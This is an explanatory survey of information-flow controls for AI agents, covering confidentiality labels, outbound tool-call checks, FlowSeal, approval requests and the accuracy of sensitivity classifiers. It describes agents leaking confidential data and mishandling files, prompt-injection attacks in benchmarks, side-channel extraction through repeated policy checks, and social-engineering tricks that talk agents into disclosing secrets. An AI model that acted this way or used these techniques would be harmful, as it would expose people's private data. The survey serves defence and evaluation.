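FIDES assumes by default that every input affected every output, which Kolluri and colleagues call a "conservative over-approximation". This assumption will often restrict text that contains nothing secret, but it won't give the model's text too loose a label as long as the input labels are correct.

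Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that allows a looser label without having to trust a measure of influence. The method picks out the messages that seem to matter, then has the model write its answer again from those messages alone. If it leaves out something important, the answer may get worse, but the new text can't copy from a message the model wasn't given. The choice of messages could still reveal a little about the ones left out, because the method looks at all of them when choosing.

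### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. A run has this property if repeating the agent's exact sequence of steps with different secrets in storage would always produce the same public data.

Let *g* be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any two starting states *d*₁ and *d*₂ with the same public data, *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also have the same public data. The formal argument assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, but most products add some randomness.

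The property covers direct flows, such as copying a secret file into a public one, but not what someone can infer from the agent's choice of steps. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) explains the definition in terms of ordinary programs, as a test of whether the commands that ran would still leak if the conditions that selected them were removed. Denning's example of an implicit flow passes this test, because without the condition on *a*, only a command that sets *b* to zero remains.

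An agent can leak information in the same way. Suppose Alex tells his agent to read the sales figures in Priya's message and cancel Friday's celebration dinner if they are bad. The cancellation contains only a booking number, which the restaurant already has, but a manager there who knows what the dinner was for can work out that sales were poor.

The simplest version of FIDES would probably stop the cancellation, because the booking number would inherit the label {Alex}. But FIDES can also insert a stored value that keeps its own label. If that label lets both Alex and the restaurant read the booking number, the cancellation satisfies the confidentiality rule, which compares the arguments' labels with the recipients. The agent sends nothing when sales are good, so the manager can also learn something from not receiving a message.

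One such decision reveals only the answer to a yes-or-no question. An attacker who can repeat it learns much more, since 20 answers are enough to identify one value out of a million. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes this danger in CaMeL, another agent system that tracks labels. When CaMeL's policy blocks an attempt, ordinary software outside the tracked part of the system starts another. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker could use repeated attempts to extract the whole secret one answer at a time.

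Explicit secrecy also ignores timing and the size of network messages. If an agent takes much longer to answer when it finds a relevant contract, an observer may be able to guess that the contract exists without reading it.

This is a reasonable compromise for accidental leaks, in which an agent usually puts confidential text straight into a message. It is weaker against someone who can influence the agent's decisions and watch the results. TaintDroid made the same compromise.

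### Non-interference

A stronger property, non-interference, requires that changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can observe. Unlike explicit secrecy, it takes into account that different secrets might have led the agent to take different steps.

This is hard to guarantee when the decisions happen inside a language model. The software would have to assume that everything the agent does after reading a secret depends on that secret. According to Costa and colleagues, enforcing non-interference would essentially bar the agent from calling any tool that may change public data once a tool may have read secret data. After opening Priya's message, Alex's agent couldn't cancel the dinner, or even publish an announcement that Alex had written in advance. Much office work involves reading private material and then contacting other people, so this would rule out most of what makes an agent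 useful.

More careful designs may avoid some of this problem. Garby and colleagues created a programming language for agents in which a program can process sensitive or untrusted text in a separate conversation and then discard that conversation. The main conversation never contains the text, so its label doesn't rise. They used the proof checker Lean to prove a form of non-interference for every program in the language. Secrets can still affect whether a program finishes. Programs can also explicitly declare untrusted data trusted, but this doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

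They tested an agent written in this language on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks turned off and 18 with them on. The sample is small, and the main obstacles involved trust, such as whether to make a payment based on an untrusted file. The test shows that an agent with a proof of non-interference can do useful work, but it gives little evidence of how such an agent would handle an inbox full of confidential mail.

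*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) instead tracks decisions by having the model write a complete plan, including the conditions for each action, before any tool runs. If the plan says to cancel the dinner when sales are bad, the software can detect that the cancellation depends on the sales figures and treat it as equally confidential. The software also doesn't show the model whether the plan passed the check, so the model can't keep revising a rejected plan until it passes.

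With SPA's label checks turned on, task completion on AgentDojo fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the fall to the rules on trust, which rejected plans that used untrusted results in sensitive actions. It is therefore still unclear how much task completion would fall if the labels tracked only confidentiality.

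## Checking labels before data leaves

The outbound check holds each tool call while it identifies who would receive the data and compares those recipients with the data's label. Depending on the result, it allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

Costa and colleagues tested this check on agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, by planting instructions in the material the agents read during AgentDojo's simulated tasks. A basic agent carried out 152 of the attacks without the check, but when the check was added, it carried out none that broke the rules. The benchmark still counted a few attacks as successes, partly because the rules allowed some of what the attackers wanted, such as a Slack message that contained no link and revealed nothing confidential.

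### A rule for Teams messages

Microsoft has published a complete rule for one tool, which posts messages to channels in Teams. The rule uses Rego, a language for writing access policies, and the software applies it in this order:

1. If the agent's context is trusted, post the message.
2. If it isn't, get the list of the channel's members from the Teams server and remove everyone who may read the text. If nobody is left, post the message.
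3. If anybody is left, ask the user, and identify the people who would newly see the content.

In Microsoft's example, the context is untrusted and only two accounts may read the message, which gives the date of a product announcement. If those two accounts are the channel's only members, the software posts the message without asking the user. If the channel has a third member, the software sends the user a request that includes that member's account ID. In a trusted context, the software would post the same message to a channel of any size.

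The software has to look up a channel's members because the channel's name doesn't show who can read it. The list is only accurate at the time of the lookup, and someone who joins later may be able to read earlier messages. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, has the same limitation because it cannot control what a recipient does after delivery.

Many tools have no list of members. For these, Microsoft suggests rules based on the hints MCP tools provide about themselves. A tool that only reads data within a closed system can always run. A tool that reads from the outside world, such as a web search, can run only if everything the agent sends it is public, because search terms are outgoing data too. A tool that can destroy something might always need a person's approval.

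### Covering every way out

Costa and colleagues treat the agent's reply to its user as harmless, so they check only tool calls. These checks would miss a reply containing an image whose address carries stolen data. They note that software can instead check every action the agent proposes, including the final reply.

*AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), similarly advises developers to put replies, messages to other agents, notes saved to memory and log entries through the same filter. The filter scans text for things like passwords and account numbers instead of comparing labels, but a label check needs to cover the same outputs. AWS also recommends logging what the filter found, what it did and where the data was going. A sudden rise in blocked messages can reveal an attack in progress.

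*APPA* (2026) describes a system that could also catch a single shell command that reads a private file and uploads it. The system works out what label a tool call would produce before the tool runs, so it can stop the command before it reads the file. If the tool runs, the system checks the actual result before adding it to the context. Like FIDES, it requires advance information about what each tool can read.

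### Permitted flow and trusted action

Kolluri and colleagues use two basic rules, which they take from the design of FIDES.

Permitted flow allows an agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. If *R* is the set of recipients and *S* is the set of people who may read the data, the rule requires *R* ⊆ *S*. The second step of the Teams policy tests this condition.

Trusted action allows a tool call only if the model chose the tool in a trusted context and the inputs that matter are also trusted. For example, a developer might require a message's recipient to be trusted but let its text draw on an untrusted web search.

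Used alone, permitted flow doesn't stop prompt injection. An attacker could still make the agent send a colleague a false summary, though not send the colleague's secrets to a stranger. Trusted action alone stops the attacker from steering the agent, but places no limit on where the agent sends data when nobody is attacking. Designers can require both rules or let a call through if it satisfies either one:

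| Material that influenced the call | Recipients | Both rules required | Either rule suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trusted | All may read the data | Allowed | Allowed |
| All trusted | Some may not read it | Stopped | Allowed |
| Some untrusted | All may read the data | Stopped | Allowed |
| Some untrusted | Some may not read it | Stopped | Stopped |

"Stopped" here means the software refuses the call or asks a person. Both designs stop the GitHub attack, which belongs in the last row.

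The second row shows the important difference. If either rule suffices, an agent can release data to people who aren't on the data's list of readers, provided that no attacker could have influenced the decision. This is called robust declassification. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command shell for agents, states the condition as a guarantee that the release "does not happen under adversarial influence". The Teams policy works this way, and Kolluri and colleagues use it for tools that send data out.

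The argument for allowing releases in a trusted context without confirmation is that the user probably wants them. If Alex tells his agent to send Priya's sales figures to Marco, he has already made the decision, and asking him to confirm it would be a nuisance. Costa and colleagues say that such releases "can be assumed to be intentional".

That assumption fails when the model makes a mistake. Suppose Alex's company treats mail from colleagues as trusted, and Alex asks the agent to handle his unanswered mail. The agent reads the messages from Priya and Marco. Its context is still trusted, so the either-rule design lets it send Marco the figures without asking, although nobody told it to. Microsoft uses this case to show how labels prevent accidental leaks, but its explanation relies on permitted flow alone. The Teams policy in the same article, applied to email, would stop the message only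 if something in the inbox counted as untrusted.

Cyberhaven's test, in which agents put confidential board material into public reports, shows the same problem. A company would normally label its own board papers as trusted, so robust declassification would have let the reports out. Kolluri and colleagues accept this limit, writing that labels can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a safeguard against a model that invents facts or misreads its task.

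An organisation that worries about mistakes as much as about attacks should therefore apply permitted flow to confidential data even in a trusted context, and have a person approve any exceptions. This means asking Alex to confirm some things he has already requested.

### Choosing a rule for each action

Kolluri and colleagues require trusted action for anything with serious consequences, such as a payment, where the main danger isn't disclosure. The choice is harder for an agent that uses a web browser, because the same tool can do very different things. One click may follow a link, and another may delete an account. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, choose the rule according to the action and the website:

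- The agent may always look at the current page.
- On websites where the user may have an account, clicking, opening pages and submitting forms require trusted action, because the site would treat them as the user's own decisions.
- On other websites, these actions need to satisfy only one of the two rules. So does filling in a form on any site without submitting it, since a page can transmit text as the agent enters it.
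- The agent may never run arbitrary code in the browser.

If an action breaks its rule, the software asks the user. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 28 simulated websites. They made the test severe by letting the attacker dictate a model's output whenever that model had read untrusted content. None of the 56 attacks succeeded.

The test assumed correct labels and a user who could always tell a harmful request from a harmless one. The labels also represent each website as a single reader, so they can't always distinguish one user of a social network from another.

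### FlowSeal

Neither rule depends on a message's content. In September 2026, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* introduced FlowSeal, which adds a model that checks the content. FlowSeal is meant to stop people from talking a personal agent into revealing someone's secrets. In one scenario, Jane's agent holds details of Mark's mental health, and his former wife, Emily, wants them.

Earlier defences put privacy rules in the agent's instructions, such as asking Mark for consent first. These rules work only if the model detects that it is about to disclose something. The researchers got round them by presenting the disclosure as shared work, by inferring information from what the agent did instead of what it wrote, or by splitting the request and the disclosure between two channels. These attacks did not need prompt injection.

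FlowSeal starts with a register of sensitive records. Each entry lists the record's text, category, owner and permitted recipients. The owner can add entries by hand, or software can infer them from contact lists and access permissions.

An interceptor, made of ordinary code that the agent cannot bypass, then handles every tool call. When the agent reads something, the interceptor notes any registered records in it. When the agent tries to write or share something, the interceptor checks the recipient. It lets the message through if the owner has listed the recipient as trusted, and stops it if the owner has blocked them. For anyone else, it gathers the records that the recipient is not allowed to receive and passes them, with the proposed text, to a separate model.

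This model, the content checker, judges whether the text reveals, confirms, denies or paraphrases any of the records, and outputs only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". It isn't given the conversation, including Emily's explanation of why she needs the details. FlowSeal assumes from the start that every record may have influenced the agent, so in practice most messages to people the owner has neither trusted nor blocked depend on the checker.

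The agent also gets instructions on how to work with the system, including how to ask an owner for consent.

### FlowSeal's results

The main test ran 105 scenarios three times each. DeepSeek-V3.2 ran the agent, and DeepSeek-R1 judged what had leaked. The researchers compared FlowSeal with a prompt about privacy norms, a model that filtered outgoing messages, and three versions of a consent procedure written by an automated search. The first three columns of figures show the share of sensitive items that leaked under each attack. The last shows how often the agent completed ordinary tasks that required no sensitive information.

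| Defence | Disguised as shared work | Inferred from actions | Split across channels | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent procedure, version 1 | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% |
| Consent procedure, version 2 | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| Consent procedure, version 3 | 51.8% | 69.7% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Privacy-norms prompt | 89.9% | 67.7% | 43.8% | 56.8% |
| Output filter | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% |
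| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

FlowSeal leaked far less than every other defence and completed almost as many ordinary tasks as the best of them. The later versions of the consent procedure did better than the first against the attacks the automated search had found, but worse against all three new attacks.

FlowSeal also leaked only 0.5% and 3.3% of items in attacks adapted from two other benchmarks. Under the shared-work attack, FlowSeal leaked 1.9% when GPT-4.1-mini ran the agent and 0.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. These models date from 2025, so the figures for the other defences may not describe current agents.

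In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the agent leaked 34.7% of items with a defence called PrivacyChecker and none with FlowSeal. PrivacyChecker advises the agent but cannot block it, and in one run it approved the disclosure because the attacker's page presented it as part of medical treatment. The test counted only facts the agent copied word for word, so it would have missed paraphrases.

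The researchers then removed or replaced parts of FlowSeal and repeated the shared-work attack:

| Version of FlowSeal | Items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers "BLOCKED" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always answers "SAFE" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

An interceptor whose checker approves everything leaks almost as much as no interceptor. Intercepting every call is necessary, but most of the protection comes from the checker's decisions. Blocking everything is impractical because the agent then completes no tasks. The version that blocks everything also leaked slightly more than the complete system, which suggests that differences of about one percentage point mean little.

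Leakage rose from 0.5% to 8.8% without the instructions to the agent, although the paper says they are not critical for security. The enforced part of FlowSeal apparently works much better when the agent cooperates, so 8.8% may be a better guide than 0.5% to leakage when someone completely fools the agent.

FlowSeal's biggest drawback appears when sharing is the right thing to do. In another test, where the request was legitimate and the owner would consent if asked, FlowSeal's agent disclosed only 32.7% of the items it should have, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the four other defences. The researchers attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. It made 0.71 requests per run, against 0.92 to 1.01 for the others. That is only about a quarter fewer requests, while the disclosure rate was lower by roughly half or more, so there is probably another cause as well. The 72.4% figure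 does not reflect this problem because none of the ordinary tasks required sensitive information.

### How far FlowSeal's guarantee goes

The paper proves that FlowSeal never sends text derived from a protected record to an unauthorised recipient, unless the checker wrongly answers "SAFE". This exception is large, because the proof establishes that the interceptor will consult the checker but not how often the checker is right, which can only be measured by experiment.

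The researchers say the checker mainly fails on paraphrases, especially when a sensitive detail is part of a longer sentence. An attacker might also spread one fact across several messages that each look harmless. In one published run, the checker approved a vague draft, then blocked the same draft when the agent tried to post it. The block prevented a leak, but the checker's decisions were inconsistent. FlowSeal also lets the agent rewrite a blocked message and try again, which gives an unreliable checker more chances to make a mistake.

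The guarantee covers only registered records. In another run, the agent released a health detail that nobody had registered, so the checker had nothing to compare it with. The guarantee also does not cover prompt injection.

In FlowSeal, an owner's consent makes a recipient trusted for particular records, but the published procedure sends anything to a trusted recipient without checking the content. A developer who lost track of which records the consent covered would let that recipient receive all the others too.

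*Agent libOS* gives models a more limited role than FlowSeal does. A model that judges content can veto a release or refer it to a person, but cannot authorise one. Its mistakes can therefore block harmless messages but can't override the labels. FlowSeal allows a model to override the labels, which is riskier but lets harmless messages go out without a person's approval.

Ordinary software checks each tool call in FIDES, so the paper's claim that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the model is incorrect.

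FIDES compares labels, while FlowSeal's checker reads the text. Once Jane's agent had read Mark's records and a message from Emily, FIDES would block any reply to Emily that the agent wrote in that context, even one with only general advice about co-parenting. FlowSeal can let the advice through, but it could also let the diagnosis through by mistake. The researchers did not run FIDES on their scenarios, so they offer no measured comparison of the two.

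### What the approving person should see

When the software refers a decision to a person, that person needs enough information to make it. A typical approval request shows only the next action, which can look harmless. For instance, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions make the agent copy the individual invoice lines into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the invoice lines.

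This example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| Information in the request | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
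| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The best request quoted the user's original restriction, showed the exact file and recipient, and included one statement that the file came from the individual invoice lines and would go to the auditor. Each claim linked to the events behind it. The request left the person to judge whether the action broke the rules.

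Giving people more information clearly helped, but the benefit of adding the combined statement is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the statement.

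Even with the best approval request, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. Half of the actions in that experiment were unsafe, and people at work, who rarely see a harmful request, may well be less alert. The zero attack rate for SPIDES assumes that users make no mistakes, so it is too optimistic for any attack that reaches an approval request.

The software should build the approval request from its own records, because an agent under an attacker's influence could describe its action misleadingly. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a new check if any details change after the person reviews them. *Agent libOS* ties each single-use approval to one sender, one destination and one exact piece of content.

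Sometimes the software can't establish where a file came from. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built reports this as "unknown" instead of treating the file as safe, and in their tests it blocked both actions involving such files and clear violations. An outbound check could treat missing labels the same way.

The request in Microsoft's Teams policy rightly focuses on who would newly see the message, which is the fact that matters. But it describes sending as an action that would "declassify" the message to users with certain IDs, and few people could judge that. Including the users' names, the sensitive passage and its source would help. Microsoft suggests highlighting what the agent is about to share more widely, and with whom.

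### Why frequent requests weaken attention

People who see many similar requests start to approve them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't explain the effect of the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

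Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent's work depended on factors such as their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. They warn against software that treats repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants, because the user may be tired of answering. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and when the agent exceeded its authority, a person had usually approved the action.

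Labels can reduce the number of approval requests, because the software needs to ask only about actions that break a rule. Broader approvals would reduce it further, but they are riskier for releasing secrets than for endorsing untrusted content. Kolluri and colleagues let a user endorse an untrusted email once, so that an agent can complete ten tasks listed in it without ten separate approvals. They deliberately left out an equivalent for confidential data, and the user approves each release separately, because whether a secret is acceptable to share depends on who will receive it and why.

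## How accurately data can be classified

The outbound check does not verify labels, so it can apply its rule correctly and still let out a salary list that has the wrong label. Under-labelling, or giving data a label too low for its sensitivity, allows leaks. Over-labelling, or giving it a label too high, blocks harmless work or adds to the approval requests that people learn to ignore. Every method of choosing a first label produces both errors.

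### Where a first label comes from

| Source of the label | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access lists and repository visibility | Who can open the item now | Whether all those people should be able to |
| A person's choice | Circumstances the text doesn't mention | Whatever people forget, or label out of habit |
| Pattern matching | Data in a fixed format, such as card numbers | Plans, opinions and anything in free wording |
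| Trained classifiers | Text that resembles their training examples | Unfamiliar subjects and formats |
| Language models | Meaning, even in unusual wording | Facts that are sensitive for reasons outside the text |

Access lists are the easiest source of labels to obtain, because mail servers and file stores already keep them. But a list records who can read a file, which may be far more people than should. If the personnel department saves a salary spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company can open, the check would let an agent send the salaries to any employee. Few employees would have come across the file, but an agent can find it in seconds. Microsoft warns that generative AI amplifies the risk of oversharing in this way. The list would still stop the agent from sending the salaries outside the company. Access lists can also label public content as private. For example, a private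 repository may contain a standard software licence that anyone can read online, but the agent has to treat that copy as private.

The person who writes a document may know that the deal it mentions is still secret, which a scanner could not detect from the text. In Purview, administrators can recommend a label to the writer, set a default, or require people to choose a label before they can save a document. Microsoft cautions that default and compulsory labels can both be inaccurate if users have no training. It also says that labelling becomes noticeably less effective when people have more than five main labels to choose from. A 2026 change described by Microsoft lets an automatic rule replace a lower label on a stored file, even if a person chose that label, which improves accuracy only where the rule is right more often than the people.

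The other three sources inspect the content. Pattern matching looks for text in a known format. For a card number, software can check the final digit, which is calculated from the others, and a rule may also require a word like "card" nearby. A trained classifier learns from examples that people have sorted, then scores each new text. Lowering the score needed to flag a text catches more secrets but also flags more harmless text. A language model can work from a written description of what is sensitive, with few examples or none.

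### Tests on personal data

Most of the recent tests concern personal data, such as names and identity numbers. They report recall, the share of sensitive items that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

Several of these tests include Presidio, an open-source detector from Microsoft that relies heavily on patterns. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares Presidio's results on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) covers maths lessons, and *PIIBench* (2026) combines ten public datasets.

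| Text that Presidio examined | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 75.5% | 89.3% |
| Unfamiliar data | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| Maths tutoring | 25.4% | 74.7% |
| Ten datasets combined | 15.2% | 12.7% |

Presidio did badly on the maths lessons because it mistook numbers in the exercises for identifiers. The 12.7% in the last row is partly a result of strict scoring, which gives credit only if a detector marks exactly the right characters and names the right category. Labelling a document only requires detecting that it contains a card number somewhere, so Presidio would probably do better at that than its score suggests. But the tests also differ on the items that patterns should suit best. Presidio found every US Social Security number in *Mind the Gap* and none of the 23 card numbers in *PIIBench*.

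*REDACT* (2026) separates items by sensitivity. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, while GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio also found 2% of items that appeared only in part, such as the last digits of a number.

Older software can still do better than language models at some tasks. In *Mind the Gap*, a Qwen model had the best overall score but missed 22% of people's names in the unfamiliar data, while spaCy, a language-processing library, found 95% of the names. An organisation would therefore do better to use patterns for numbers and a language model for free text than to rely on either alone.

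Figures that developers report for their own detectors warrant more caution. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a combined precision and recall score of 98.7% on its developers' own set of 1,124 queries. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), also a test by the developers, pattern rules score 100% on email addresses and access tokens and 95.5% on bank cards. These results are plausible for well-formed identifiers, but a company's files also contain many other kinds of data.

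*GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports more modest results on harder material. Its detector found 72% of the personal data in legal texts and 68% in medical texts. The same study includes a test of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which found 64% to 67%, but about three quarters of its flags were wrong. The makers of a competing detector ran this test, so it is not independent evidence about OpenAI's product.

In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) compared a small detector they built at Cisco with three larger ones. They had a language model relabel two public datasets according to their own definitions. Their detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in 9 under the original ones.

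### Disagreement about what is sensitive

The two sets of labels often conflicted. For five categories in one dataset, including credit cards and passports, 59% to 86% of the examples marked positive in either set were positive only in the original labels. One was the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which was originally labeled as containing a passport number although it doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin asked two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to judge a sample of these disagreements. The models agreed with the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases, so the right answer often remained debatable.

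Hsu and Berlin add that datasets may differ on whether the last four digits of a card number, or a business phone number, count as sensitive. An accuracy figure therefore means little until an organisation has decided what it wants to protect.

Grading sensitivity is harder than spotting an identifier. In *REDACT*, judgements of how sensitive an item was agreed 90.5% of the time, which looks reassuring. But if nearly all items belong to one grade, judges who assign grades at random in the same proportions will also agree most of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

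κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*REDACT* reports a kappa of 0.25, which means the judgements achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement over chance. This implies chance agreement of about 87%.

Government files provide a test closer to confidential office work. US law lets agencies withhold the opinions and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested whether language models could recognise such material in 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents and emails. Human annotators had marked 29% of the sentences as such material. They marked a suggestion to announce an expansion of the AmeriCorps volunteer programme, but not a finding that up to 20,000 prisoners might be receiving benefits improperly. The finding is a fact rather than advice, although an agency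 might well find it more embarrassing than the suggestion.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a classifier trained on marked sentences | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, plain question | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning steps and difficult examples | 54.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, several calls that vote | 76.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain question | 55.4% | 80.8% |

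Changing only the prompts and the number of calls raised Qwen's recall from 40% to 80%, but produced many more false flags. No method had both high precision and high recall. The BERT figures come from an earlier study and may be too favourable, because that study used sentences from the same officials in both its training and test data.

Larger current models may do better, since Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025 and Qwen3.5 9B is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. But an organisation with millions of documents has good reason to use a cheap model. It may also be unable to send unreviewed secrets to an outside service, which is why Larooij and Graus tested a local model.

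These methods classified single sentences, but documents contain many. The best Qwen method wrongly flagged about 27% of the ordinary sentences. If its errors were independent, a memo of ten ordinary sentences would have a 96% chance of at least one false flag. Software that labels whole documents would need a stricter rule than flagging a memo if any sentence looks sensitive.

Larooij and Graus also note that earlier classifiers' accuracy changed when the documents came from a different official or when a different reviewer had marked them. A classifier apparently learns, in part, one reviewer's habits.

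Those habits can favour secrecy. Thomas Kean, who chaired the US commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. His figure was an impression, not a measurement, but officials do have an incentive to over-classify, because they may be punished for letting a secret out and are seldom punished for marking a harmless paper Secret. A classifier trained on such markings would learn to over-label, and an outbound check would then enforce those overly strict labels every time.

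### When secrets are rare

Almost a third of the White House sentences were sensitive. The share is probably much smaller in most company archives, which would greatly lower precision. For example, a hypothetical company might have 1,000,000 documents, 2% of them sensitive, and a classifier that detects 90% of the sensitive documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
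|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmless | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flags are correct, a precision of 27%. The classifier is much more likely to flag a sensitive document than a harmless one, but there are 49 harmless documents for every sensitive one.

If the classifier had perfect recall and found all 20,000 sensitive documents, its precision would rise only to 29%. Reducing the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise precision to 65%. The best Qwen method had 54% precision on real data, but this would fall to about 6% in a collection where 2% of sentences were sensitive, if its error rates stayed the same.

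Many benchmarks contain far more identifiers than ordinary text does, so they can hide a detector's tendency to over-flag. A test should therefore include plenty of ordinary material. Hsu and Berlin did this by setting each detector's threshold according to how often it raised flags on 100,000 real chatbot conversations.

### What changes when an agent reads many documents

An agent's output takes the strictest label among its sources, so one false flag is enough to restrict everything the agent writes afterwards. Suppose the invented classifier's errors are independent, meaning that an error on one document doesn't make an error on another more likely. The chance that an agent meets at least one false flag while reading *n* harmless documents is:

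1 − 0.95ⁿ

An error rate that is tolerable for a person opening one file at a time can be a serious nuisance for an agent that reads many. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless documents and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 40% for a task with 10 harmless documents and 64% for one with 20. To keep that chance down to 5% for the 20-document task, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 400.

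When an agent draws on several sensitive documents, a correct label on any one of them protects the whole output, even if the classifier missed the others. If an agent writes a report from three sensitive documents, the chance that the classifier missed all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A false flag can also make up for a miss. If an agent reads one sensitive document that the classifier missed and nine harmless ones, there is a 37% chance that a false flag will restrict the output anyway.

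The protection is incomplete when labels specify who may read the content, because a correct label on a legal memo still lets lawyers see details from a personnel file that the classifier missed. An agent that reads only one sensitive document has a 10% chance of treating it as harmless, because there is no second label to catch the error.

Errors are often correlated, because a classifier makes similar errors on similar documents and an agent's task usually involves similar documents. Suppose the classifier has no information linking the code name "Heron" to a takeover. It may then miss all three Heron documents. In the extreme case, the classifier always misses either all the documents on a subject or none, and the chance of missing all three is 10%, a hundred times what it would be if errors were independent.

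Correlation also changes the pattern of false flags. In the same extreme case, an agent that reads 20 harmless documents per task would encounter a false flag in only 5% of tasks, instead of 64%. But the blocked tasks would all belong to the same few people. A maths tutor whose exercises look like identity numbers might find nearly every task blocked, while colleagues see no problem. A company-wide average would hide this, so an organisation should measure errors separately for each department and type of document.

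A second detector helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. In *Mind the Gap*, recall on unfamiliar data fell from 92% to 79% for the Qwen language model and by 11 percentage points for Presidio. Presidio still caught identity numbers reliably, so it could catch those the language model missed.

### Sensitivity that is not in the document

Some facts reveal a secret only when combined. For example, a calendar shows that a finance director will be in Rotterdam on Tuesday, an invoice shows that the company has hired a law firm known for takeovers, and a meeting-room booking includes the name of a Rotterdam competitor. Each fact may be harmless alone, but together they suggest a takeover. The usual rule for combining labels doesn't help, because it gives the combined data the strictest of the three labels, and all three are low.

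Agents make this more likely, because people often use them to collect and summarise related facts. A rule could raise the label when an agent has read more than a certain number of staff records, for example, because a whole directory is more useful to a fraudster than one phone number. That rule would not detect the takeover. A model that reads the finished message might, but only if someone had told it that the takeover was secret. If the agent gathered the facts in separate tasks, even a good rule about combinations would need a record of the earlier tasks.

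Sensitivity also changes with time. Quarterly sales figures are secret only until the company announces them. A staff list can become sensitive when managers start planning redundancies. In the White House test, whether a sentence qualified depended partly on whether officials had already made the decision, which a model cannot always tell from one sentence. A label can include a review date, but somebody then has to do the review. Rescanning the file won't reveal the change if the text is the same.

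Whether data is safe to send also depends on the recipient. A diagnosis may be appropriate in a message to a patient's doctor but a serious breach in one to the patient's employer. In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) tested whether language models would follow access rules when employees asked about company data. The models varied considerably in how they handled unauthorised requests while still answering legitimate ones. A classifier that outputs only "sensitive" doesn't specify who may receive the data, so its result is more useful with a list of permitted readers, which can distinguish the doctor from the employer.

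### Files without a label

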